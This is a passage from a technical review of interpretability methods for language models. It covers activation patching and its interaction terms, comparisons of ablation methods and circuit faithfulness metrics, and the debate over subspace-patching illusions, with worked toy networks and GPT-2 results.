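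Grant and colleagues think this exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models because it requires two rows of an earlier weight matrix to be multiples of each other. They add that it could arise more easily if the inputs to that matrix vary in only a few directions. Approximate cancellation has weaker requirements, and training can produce it, as it did in the regression model that Ewald and colleagues trained on two nearly identical features.

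### Why harm depends on the claim

In their talk, Grant and colleagues distinguished between claiming to have found "a" computational pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. In the three-unit network, adding the mean-difference vector makes the network answer "class A". Someone who only wants to control the answer can rely on that, at least in the contexts they have tested, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network recognises class A, because u₃ plays no part in that.

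Even a change in the null space can matter if a claim is detailed enough. When the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) multiplies (1, 1), the products are 1 and −1 in the first row and 2 and −2 in the second. The products in each row cancel, so adding (1, 1) to the input doesn't affect a claim about the matrix's output, but a claim about the separate products would be wrong.

Claims about relations between activations need the same care. A network may respond to a mismatch created by an intervention, as network B does, without comparing the two activations on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues conclude that any divergence outside the null space could be harmful. They propose a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones, but it restricts harmless divergences as well as harmful ones.

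### What patching one component estimates

Even if a patched state is natural, the effect of the patch may not be due to the patched component alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the causal paths that produce it.

They begin with a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted input that removes it. The corrupted input changes the component under study and also its bypass, which is everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream by another route. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the running sum from earlier layers and the other heads in its own layer. The component and the bypass can each be in their clean or corrupted state, which gives four possible outputs:

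| | Bypass clean | Bypass corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ |
| Component corrupted | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ |

Y₁₁ and Y₀₀ come from ordinary runs, and the other two come from patched runs. Researchers can patch the corrupted component into the clean run, which they call noising, or the clean component into the corrupted run, which they call denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the effect of noising the natural indirect effect (NIE) and that of denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference is the interaction (INT):

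NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

PIE = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

INT = NIE − PIE = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ − Y₁₀ + Y₀₀

The NIE is therefore PIE + INT. Researchers commonly rank components by noising and treat each score as the component's own contribution, but the score also depends on the state of the rest of the network.

In Network A, let the score be +1 for the answer "match" and −1 for "differ", so that it equals a × b. The clean input has a = b = 1, the corrupted input has a = b = −1, and the researcher patches b. Noising breaks the match and lowers the score from 1 to −1, so the NIE is 2. Denoising also breaks a match, so the PIE is −2 and the interaction is 4. The clean value of b therefore appears to raise the score in the noising experiment and lower it in the denoising experiment.

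Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of the interaction depends on distance and curvature. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, let δ_B be the same for the bypass, and let Ψ be the function that converts the residual stream into the output score. The four runs put the residual stream at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. INT is the change in Ψ along one side minus the change along the opposite side. If Ψ is smooth, integrating its second derivative over the parallelogram gives

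INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives. In network A, both distances are 2 and the mixed second derivative of a × b is 1, so INT = 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

So |INT| is at most the product of the two distances and the largest curvature in the parallelogram. The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass does not change, or if their effects add, as they always do when Ψ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum). A larger distance raises the upper limit but does not guarantee a large interaction. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads from clean to corrupted, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

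### Experiments with attention heads

To find out whether interactions matter in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several language models by NIE and by PIE. They report the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. When the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names. When the corrupted sentence had new names, none of them repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

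They examined the last kind of corruption in detail with 1,000 pairs of sentences. The averages for four heads, measured in logit difference, show how much the effects of noising and denoising can differ for the same component. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover: copies the correct name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
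| L8H6 | S-inhibition: steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction: helps to detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover: favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads, but removing it from a clean run has little effect, and it ranks only 12th by NIE. L5H5 hardly affects the corrupted run, where no name is repeated, yet it ranks second by NIE. These figures are averages, and the effects vary widely between sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

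In contrast, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from simple programs. These models were built with Tracr, which converts a program directly into weights and stores each variable in its own set of directions. An interaction can arise in them only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Patching may therefore look more straightforward on a benchmark of compiled models than it is in trained ones.

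### Two components at once

Patching two components together adds another interaction. Let Y(∅) be the output of the clean run and Y(C) the output after patching every component in the set C from the corrupted run. For components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

Y(∅) − Y({A, B}) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where

xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

The cross-interaction, xINT, is the change in one component's effect after the other is removed. Each component matters more without the other when xINT is positive, and less when it is negative. Since NIE = PIE + INT, the joint effect is the sum of the two PIEs, the two INTs and xINT.

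In network A, patching a alone or b alone lowers the score by 2, but patching both restores the match and leaves the score unchanged. The cross-interaction is therefore 0 − 2 − 2 = −4.

GPT-2 Small provides a less artificial example. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour endings above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLP layers with their averages over similar sentences whose first year ends in 01. Replacing MLP 1 lowered the score for correct endings by 0.374, and replacing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 0.216, which suggests that the two layers partly do the same job.

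Negative cross-interactions can arise when one component depends on another's output. In the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the heads that help detect the repetition. Every pair had a negative cross-interaction, from −0.004 to −0.503. The S-inhibition heads depend on information from the heads that help detect the repetition, so removing either head in a pair reduces the other's contribution.

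The same formula applies to groups. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68 because the cross-interaction was −2.52. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name by 1.08 once the circuit has been replaced.

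### Attempts to remove the interaction

Ranking components by PIE instead of NIE excludes INT, but in the name task it also lowers the ranks of most of the heads that detect the repetition. All nine of these heads are among the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. NIE gives lower ranks to four backup heads, which behave like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

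Choosing more similar inputs reduces the interaction, but it can do so by narrowing what the test measures. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, both sentences contain a repetition, so the test barely involves the heads that detect it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that all four induction heads, including L5H5, then drop out of the top 26 heads by NIE.

A third option is to patch groups of components, which hides the interactions within each group. Interactions between groups remain, as they do between the 26 circuit heads and the other 118, and researchers have to choose the groups. A complete account of the interactions would need a term for every subset of two or more components, or about 67 million terms for 26 heads.

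Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interactions as a diagnostic. In their data, the sign of INT largely follows the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. But a single INT value does not identify what a head interacts with. All four backup heads that resemble name movers have a negative INT, yet for three of them the cross-interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in size, so the negative INT does not by itself show that they stand in for the name movers. Supporting a claim that the network compares two particular activations would require measuring the cross-interaction between those two.

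### Why a relation requires an interaction

If a network's output has no interaction between a and b for any choice of values, the output is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. Such an output responds to each activation separately, so a network needs an interaction between a and b to be sensitive to the relation between them.

Removing every interaction would thus hide the relations under study. In network A, raising b changes the score by 2 or −2, depending on a. The average effect is zero when both cases have equal weight, so a method that keeps only this average would give b no role. The PIE of −2 doesn't measure the effect of b alone either, because it comes from breaking the match in the corrupted run.

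An interaction does not imply a comparison, because chains and redundant components also interact. INT also depends on which output is measured. The toy network that Geiger and colleagues used only adds its two hidden values and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. With (0.60, 1.28) as the clean state and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, INT is zero for the total. For the answer, scored 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", INT is 1, because only the clean state exceeds the threshold.

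Hidden pathways can also create interactions. Suppose network C, like network B, outputs a, and its activations a and b match on every natural input. When a and b differ, however, its hidden unit forces the output to −1. The table compares the three networks when the clean input has a = b = 1, the corrupted input has a = b = −1 and the researcher patches b. The score for networks B and C is their output.

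| | NIE | PIE | INT | Patched states occur naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | −2 | 4 | Yes |
| Network B | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Network C | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |

Noising gives the same result for all three networks. The interaction distinguishes network B from A and C, but only because the unit's flips happen to make the output equal b. Networks A and C both have an interaction, although A compares its activations on ordinary inputs, while C merely malfunctions when its activations differ.

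The formula for INT holds whatever states the patched runs produce, so INT fully includes any interaction that comes from a hidden pathway. To distinguish such an interaction from one that comes from a real comparison, a researcher also has to know whether the patched states occur naturally. They do in network A if a and b match on only 80% of inputs. If a and b always match, every patch that breaks the match is off-distribution in network A too, and a large interaction is no longer better evidence of a real comparison than of an artefact.

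## Comparing ways of removing a component from a language model

The effect of a patch depends on which input supplies the new activation. Ablation allows even more choices, because a researcher can replace a component's activation with almost anything. The common replacements differ in what they preserve.

| Ablation | Replacement | Does the value occur naturally? | What remains of the component's own distribution | What remains of its correlation with other components |
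|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Often not | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mean | Average over a set of inputs | Often not | The average | Nothing |
| Gaussian noise | Random draw with matching mean and spread | Often not | Mean and spread of each number | Nothing |
| Resample | Value on a randomly chosen input | Yes | All of it | Nothing |
| Matched input | Value on a similar input | Yes | Most of it | Whatever the two inputs share |
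| Optimal | Constant that gives the lowest expected loss | Often not | Nothing | Nothing |

Researchers also add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the vectors that encode the input tokens. The model then computes all later activations itself, but from an input that no text could produce.

Five of the six methods completely break the component's correlation with the others, but can still give different results. Network B outputs a but flips its answer whenever a and b differ. Setting b to its average, 0, makes b differ from a on every input, so the network flips every answer and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, compared with 50% after resampling.

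### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

Around 2022, most researchers ablated components by replacing their activations with zeros or means. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed resampling the activations instead, as part of a general method for testing explanations of a network. They give three reasons in an appendix.

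Replacing a component's activation with zero or with its mean may give a value unlike any that occurs naturally. For example, if the activations are pairs of numbers that form a ring when plotted, their mean lies in the empty middle.

The second problem is that the effect on performance can then be arbitrary. Suppose a model that predicts a number happens to give larger answers when one module is set to its mean, because training never constrained its behaviour in that state. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on examples where the model usually guesses too high, but improves performance on examples where it usually guesses too low. Random patches make only the module's own value natural, not its combination with the current states of the other modules, so the appendix's claim that they avoid both problems is too optimistic.

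The third reason is that zero and mean ablation remove the variation in a module's output, which can hide the module's role. A model might normally use modules M1 and M2, but have learned during training to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is switched off. Zero or mean ablation of M2 triggers the fallback, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 gives the model wrong information, and the resulting drop in performance shows that the model was using M2.

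Causal scrubbing applies resampling to a whole hypothesis. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a network takes three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, computes activations A, B and C from them, and then computes D from A, B and C. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether z₁ is above 3, B represents whether z₂ is above 3, D represents whether at least one of these is true, and C and z₃ don't matter.

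The procedure works backwards from the output. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), for which D should represent "true":

1. Choose another input for which D should also be "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. A must now come from an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about z₁, such as (9, 5, 1), and B from one that agrees about z₂, such as (2, 1, 6). C can come from any input.
3. When computing A, keep z₁ = 9 but take z₂ and z₃ from any other input. Do the same for B, keeping z₂ = 1.
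4. Compute D from these pieces, run the rest of the network and record the loss.

The researcher repeats this over many random choices. If the hypothesis is right, every replacement preserves what matters, so the average loss should barely change. Chan and colleagues report the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly shuffled relative to the correct labels.

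This is in effect a shuffle conditioned on the quantities named in the hypothesis, so it is more careful than shuffling every activation separately. The appendix proves that those quantities keep their natural joint distribution at each step, while everything else becomes as random as that constraint allows.

Scrubbing can still break correlations that the hypothesis leaves out. Suppose A and B also encode the exact sizes of z₁ and z₂, which rise and fall together in real inputs. Scrubbing combines an A from one input with a B from another, so the pair may be unnatural even if each activation is natural on its own. A rise in the loss then has the same two explanations as a drop in accuracy after an ordinary shuffle.

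In network B, scrubbing rejects the hypothesis that the output depends only on a, even though that hypothesis is correct for every natural input. Accuracy falls to 50% because the hypothesis allows the value of b to be taken from any input. If the researcher adds b to the hypothesis as a second important activation with the same meaning as a, the two always match and accuracy returns to 100%. The test therefore favours an explanation with an unnecessary part.

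Chan and colleagues recognised part of this problem. A researcher can draw all the unimportant activations from one input or draw each from a different input, and in their appendix they treat these as tests of slightly different hypotheses. By default, they draw unimportant activations that feed into the same component from the same input, because the combined inputs should keep some of their usual correlations, "though we're not sure exactly which ones matter".

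### Noise and token replacement

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting the input, adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings and replacing a token with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The researchers then restored components to their clean state (denoising).

Their first task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, with 145 pairs of prompts. They restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject. When they used noise and restored five layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which matched an influential earlier finding by Meng and colleagues that factual recall happens in such layers. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with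 noise than with token replacement.

They also tested indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small on 500 prompts, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name with either token replacement or noise. They counted an attention head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the correct name, each method detected six of the 13 heads in the main groups of the known circuit, but the two sets of six differed. Token replacement detected one of three name movers and three of four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads, but it detected more heads than token replacement in two other groups.

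Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was disrupting the model's internal mechanisms, and gave evidence they called tentative. In clean runs, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged, while noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The split alone is weak evidence of disruption, since a working head might also divide its attention if noise had erased the information about which name was repeated.

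A better test is to restore the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. After token replacement, this brought the logit difference back fully, to 1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean run. After noise, it brought the difference back to only 0.49, so some other effect of the noise was apparently still reaching the name movers. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

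Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement where possible, but did not dismiss all results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. Token replacement can still produce off-distribution states, because the patched run mixes activations from two inputs.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from a different question: how well could the model have done without this component? They replace component A with the constant

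a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction for input x, M_A(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E is the average over inputs. There is no formula for a*, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

They argue that ablation does harm in two ways. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the other activations and produces states that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed, so the best replacement is the one that causes the least spoofing.

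Let g(a) be the expected loss with the component fixed at a, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. Zero and mean ablation each give g at one value, and resampling gives an average of g over many values, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing, because a* carries no information about the input either.

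They measured the difference for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. For the comparison with matched inputs, they used sentences with different, unrepeated names.

| Ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
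| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched input | 88.9% | 1 |

By this account, more than four fifths of the damage from resampling a typical component is spoofing. Li and Janson therefore interpret the example with M1, M2 and M3 in the opposite way to Chan and colleagues. The drop after resampling M2 shows that the model uses M2, but much of the drop comes from giving the model a wrong value, and the model could use M3 instead. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether a researcher is making a claim about which components the model uses or which it needs.

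The choice of method also affects where a mechanism appears to be. Li and Janson repeated the factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant in place of the noisy subject tokens. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so the effect appeared to be spread over more layers when noise was used.

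Fitting constants might create a mechanism that the model never had. To check this, Li and Janson kept a random set of connections and replaced everything else with fitted constants. The loss was 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a set they had optimised, so fitted constants alone can't make just any set of connections perform the task. However, a search over both the connections and the constants has much more freedom, and this comparison does not test whether such a search could succeed at a task the model never learned.

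Optimal ablation does not remove the ambiguity about relations, because it lowers accuracy to 50% both in network A, which compares a and b, and in network B, which never needed b. In network B, the best constant for b is +1 or −1, and either one differs from a on half of the inputs. The whole drop in network B's accuracy is therefore spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain. It is unavoidable in network B because a replacement that is independent of the input cannot always match a. The conditional replacement leaves network B at 100%, but by their definition it is only a partial ablation.

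### Scores for whole circuits

Researchers also use ablation to check a proposed circuit, a set of components thought to perform a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the percentage of the original performance that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect object identification, which originally scored 87% of the model's logit difference. They varied whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them, whether they replaced activations with means or resampled values, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific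 positions, had a median score well above 100%. Even with one fixed method, scores varied greatly between sentences, so a circuit can have a good average score and still fail on some examples.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a small compiled transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves it unchanged, while zero ablation destroys information the head uses. An earlier benchmark included this connection in the correct circuit but tested search methods that used resampling, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three search methods recovered it perfectly.

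A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation, while one who takes this mechanism for granted should use means over similar sentences. This difference in purpose explains disagreements between zero and mean ablation well. It explains those between mean and resample ablation less convincingly, because the two methods remove the same information if they draw on the same sentences. If the rest of the model just added up its inputs, both would give the same average logit difference. But for whole components, Miller and colleagues found that resampling gave systematically lower scores. This gap points to an interaction between the replaced activations and the circuit, which could come from a real dependence or from an artefact.

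### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has confirmed that the choice of replacement can decide a result, though it doesn't always. It made no difference in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied a model that had learned from examples to give answers one too high in addition. Ablating the relevant heads reduced accuracy on the shifted answers to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each example.

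*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that resampling can also produce artefacts. Circuits extracted from one band of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that band than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling but in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. The paper therefore attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. However, zero ablation was a poor alternative because it destroyed nearly all accuracy in the larger models.

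*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares four ways of ablating heads to find backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when other heads fail. The score is the probability that a backup head ranks above a head that isn't one. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.603 when their activations were replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled activations, 0.699 with Gaussian noise and 0.753 with means. A ranking that took account of other ablated heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four replacements. On this task, choosing the right combination of heads to ablate mattered more than choosing the replacement value.

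The most serious recent dispute concerns weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero so that circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) train a mask that keeps as few parts of the model as a task requires, and set the rest to their mean activations (mean ablation). They admit that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and that even a test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant parts with random natural values was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

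They nevertheless defend mean ablation. Unnatural values in the removed parts are harmless if the circuit doesn't depend on those parts. If it does, they expect such values to hurt performance much more often than help, so mean ablation should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. To avoid overlooking variation that matters, they also ablate the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses. They add that patching between paired prompts can miss essential parts of a circuit. In one of their programming tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never tests the part of the circuit that copies it.

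Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested the pruning method on small models trained on children's stories. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the targets to nonsense, with "is" correct after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single activations) that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task. In other circuits, some nodes had a different function after pruning than in the original model.

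These circuits also generalised badly. In a simplified version of the name task, the original model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori pruned the model 100 times using only sentences where the genders differed. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun for the gender opposite to that of the second name, and so failed when the genders were the same.

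This weakens the argument that unnatural states mostly do harm. The argument may hold for a randomly chosen ablation, but pruning searches a huge number of ablations for one that gives the desired output, and it will find the rare ones that do so by accident. Drori identified one way this can happen. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation step before the output then amplifies whatever remains, so a few small contributions can produce a confident answer. Fixing the normalisation at its original scale led to much larger circuits, but did not reliably make them generalise better.

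Drori used zero ablation, so the experiments do not settle the case against mean ablation. Zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter reported that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, so the difference in size may depend on the setting.

Another commenter suggested varying which parts to ablate as well as the replacement value. If a circuit works only because the removed parts cancel each other's effects, restoring some of them should break it. Researchers can therefore remove random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, or search for the subset that does the most damage. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines importance in a similar way. It counts a part of the model as unimportant for an input only if removing it wholly or partly,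 alone or with other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. Network B's b would fail this test, because changing it alone can activate the hidden unit.

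## Subspace patching and the dispute over interpretability illusions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation vector that, when replaced, changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that DAS can succeed by finding a direction the network does not use, which they called an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that the evidence was weak and the label was wrong.

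### A network that copies its input

The smallest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that takes a number x, computes three activations and outputs x again:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The activation h₁ follows the input but does not affect the output, so its direction is "causally disconnected". The activation h₂ is "dormant", meaning that it is zero on every natural input, but changing it would change the output. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

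Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5. The researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto the patched direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this projection to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

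| Patched part | New state | Output | Distance to the nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.83 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |
| Mixed direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.83 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Patching h₁ does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching h₂ does nothing because it is zero in both runs. Patching the mixed direction turns half of the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, which the output weight of 2 doubles to give the full effect. Patching h₁ and h₂ together gives each its own value from the source run, so h₂ stays at zero and the effect disappears. Patching a subspace can therefore have no effect even though patching a direction within it has the full effect.

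All natural states of this network have h₁ = h₃ and h₂ = 0, so they form a line. Patching h₃ alone produces (1, 0, 5), which breaks the equality and is even further from the line than the state the mixed direction produces. Both patches are off-distribution, and a researcher who judged them by distance would prefer the mixed direction. Breaking the equality is harmless here because the output does not depend on h₁. The objection to the mixed direction is that its effect depends on h₂, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

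### Why an MLP layer may contain such a direction

In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix W of each MLP layer maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the activation space.

Let n be a direction in the null space along which the source and base states differ by δ. Let r be a direction at right angles to n along which they do not differ, but which would change the model's answer if something moved it. Patching along the combination n cos α + r sin α changes the layer's output by

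δ cos α sin α · Wr

This is zero if the direction is purely n or purely r. It is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the biggest effect should find a direction that is equal parts n and r.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find both ingredients in almost any MLP layer that sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the layer has a role in the task. Because W can write in every direction of the residual stream, some pattern of activations would reproduce the signal between the two components. The layer also reads the residual stream while the signal is in it, so its activations tend to correlate with the signal. The researchers support both steps with theory and measurements, but demonstrated the full effect in only two settings.

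They also propose two tests for a suspicious direction, both of which split it into the part in the null space and the remainder. The first is to patch along the remainder alone. If the remainder is dormant, most of the effect should disappear, so an effect that persists is evidence against an illusion. The second is to check how much ordinary examples vary along each part, since they should hardly vary along a dormant remainder.

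### The name task in GPT-2 Small

In the name task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the order of the two names to the name mover heads, which begin in layer 9. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction in the 3,072 activations of this MLP layer at the last position, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They computed a third direction without DAS by averaging the gradient of the name movers' attention, which gives the direction in which a small change most shifts that attention between the names. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places.

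Each test patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch pushes the model towards the wrong name. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% means that the model, on average, no longer favours either name, and a larger fall means that it favours the wrong one. The last column shows how often the patch changed the answer.

| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
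|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – its part in the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – its part outside the null space | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – its part in the null space | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

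Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction within the layer cut its preference for that name by 46.7%. Removing the null-space part of the direction reduced the drop to 13.5%. The null-space part had a length of about 0.65 and the remainder about 0.75, close to the 0.71 that the formula predicts for each.

If effects are linear, variation along the remainder explains only roughly 8 (0.75² × 13.5) of the effect's 46.7 percentage points. The other 39 come from differences in the null space, which W would normally discard. The layer's output barely distinguished the two name orders along the gradient direction before the patch, but distinguished them strongly afterwards.

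By contrast, removing the null-space part of the residual-stream direction reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. "Null space" has a looser meaning here, because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues used the directions that don't affect the queries of three name mover heads. Those queries depend on only a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so a random direction would have about half its length in that subspace. The learned direction had 91% of its length there. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of the heads and MLP layers they checked, only the S-inhibition heads wrote to the learned direction differently depending on the name order.

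They concluded that DAS had found the real signal in the residual stream and an illusory one in the MLP layer. They recommend searching in the residual stream because every earlier component's contribution at that position passes through it and so can't bypass the patch, whereas contributions can bypass the MLP layer. However, patching the direction they consider faithful had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream.

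Two further experiments test whether one direction in one layer is a special case. DAS also found 100-dimensional subspaces, and patching them lowered the logit difference by 62% in the MLP layer and by 190% in the residual stream. The researchers then split every basis vector into its null-space part and its remainder and patched the 200 resulting directions together. This prevented differences in one part from creating changes in the other, as with h₁ and h₂ in the toy network. The effect dropped to 17% in the MLP layer but stayed at about 200% in the residual stream.

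In the other experiment, they gave a copy of the MLP layer random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They trained a subspace on the activations of this random layer and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real layer. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction is not evidence that a layer has learned something relevant, although it doesn't prove that the real layer has learned nothing.

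### Factual recall and rank-one editing

Makelov and colleagues repeated the search on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They trained a direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, drawn from eight relations. Patching the last token of one subject along this direction often made the model give the other subject's answer. Patching the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect, as did patching along the direction with its null-space part removed. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the rest of the direction.

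These patches are closely related to a method for changing what a model knows. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, overwrites a fact by editing the output matrix of one MLP layer:

W′ = W + abᵀ

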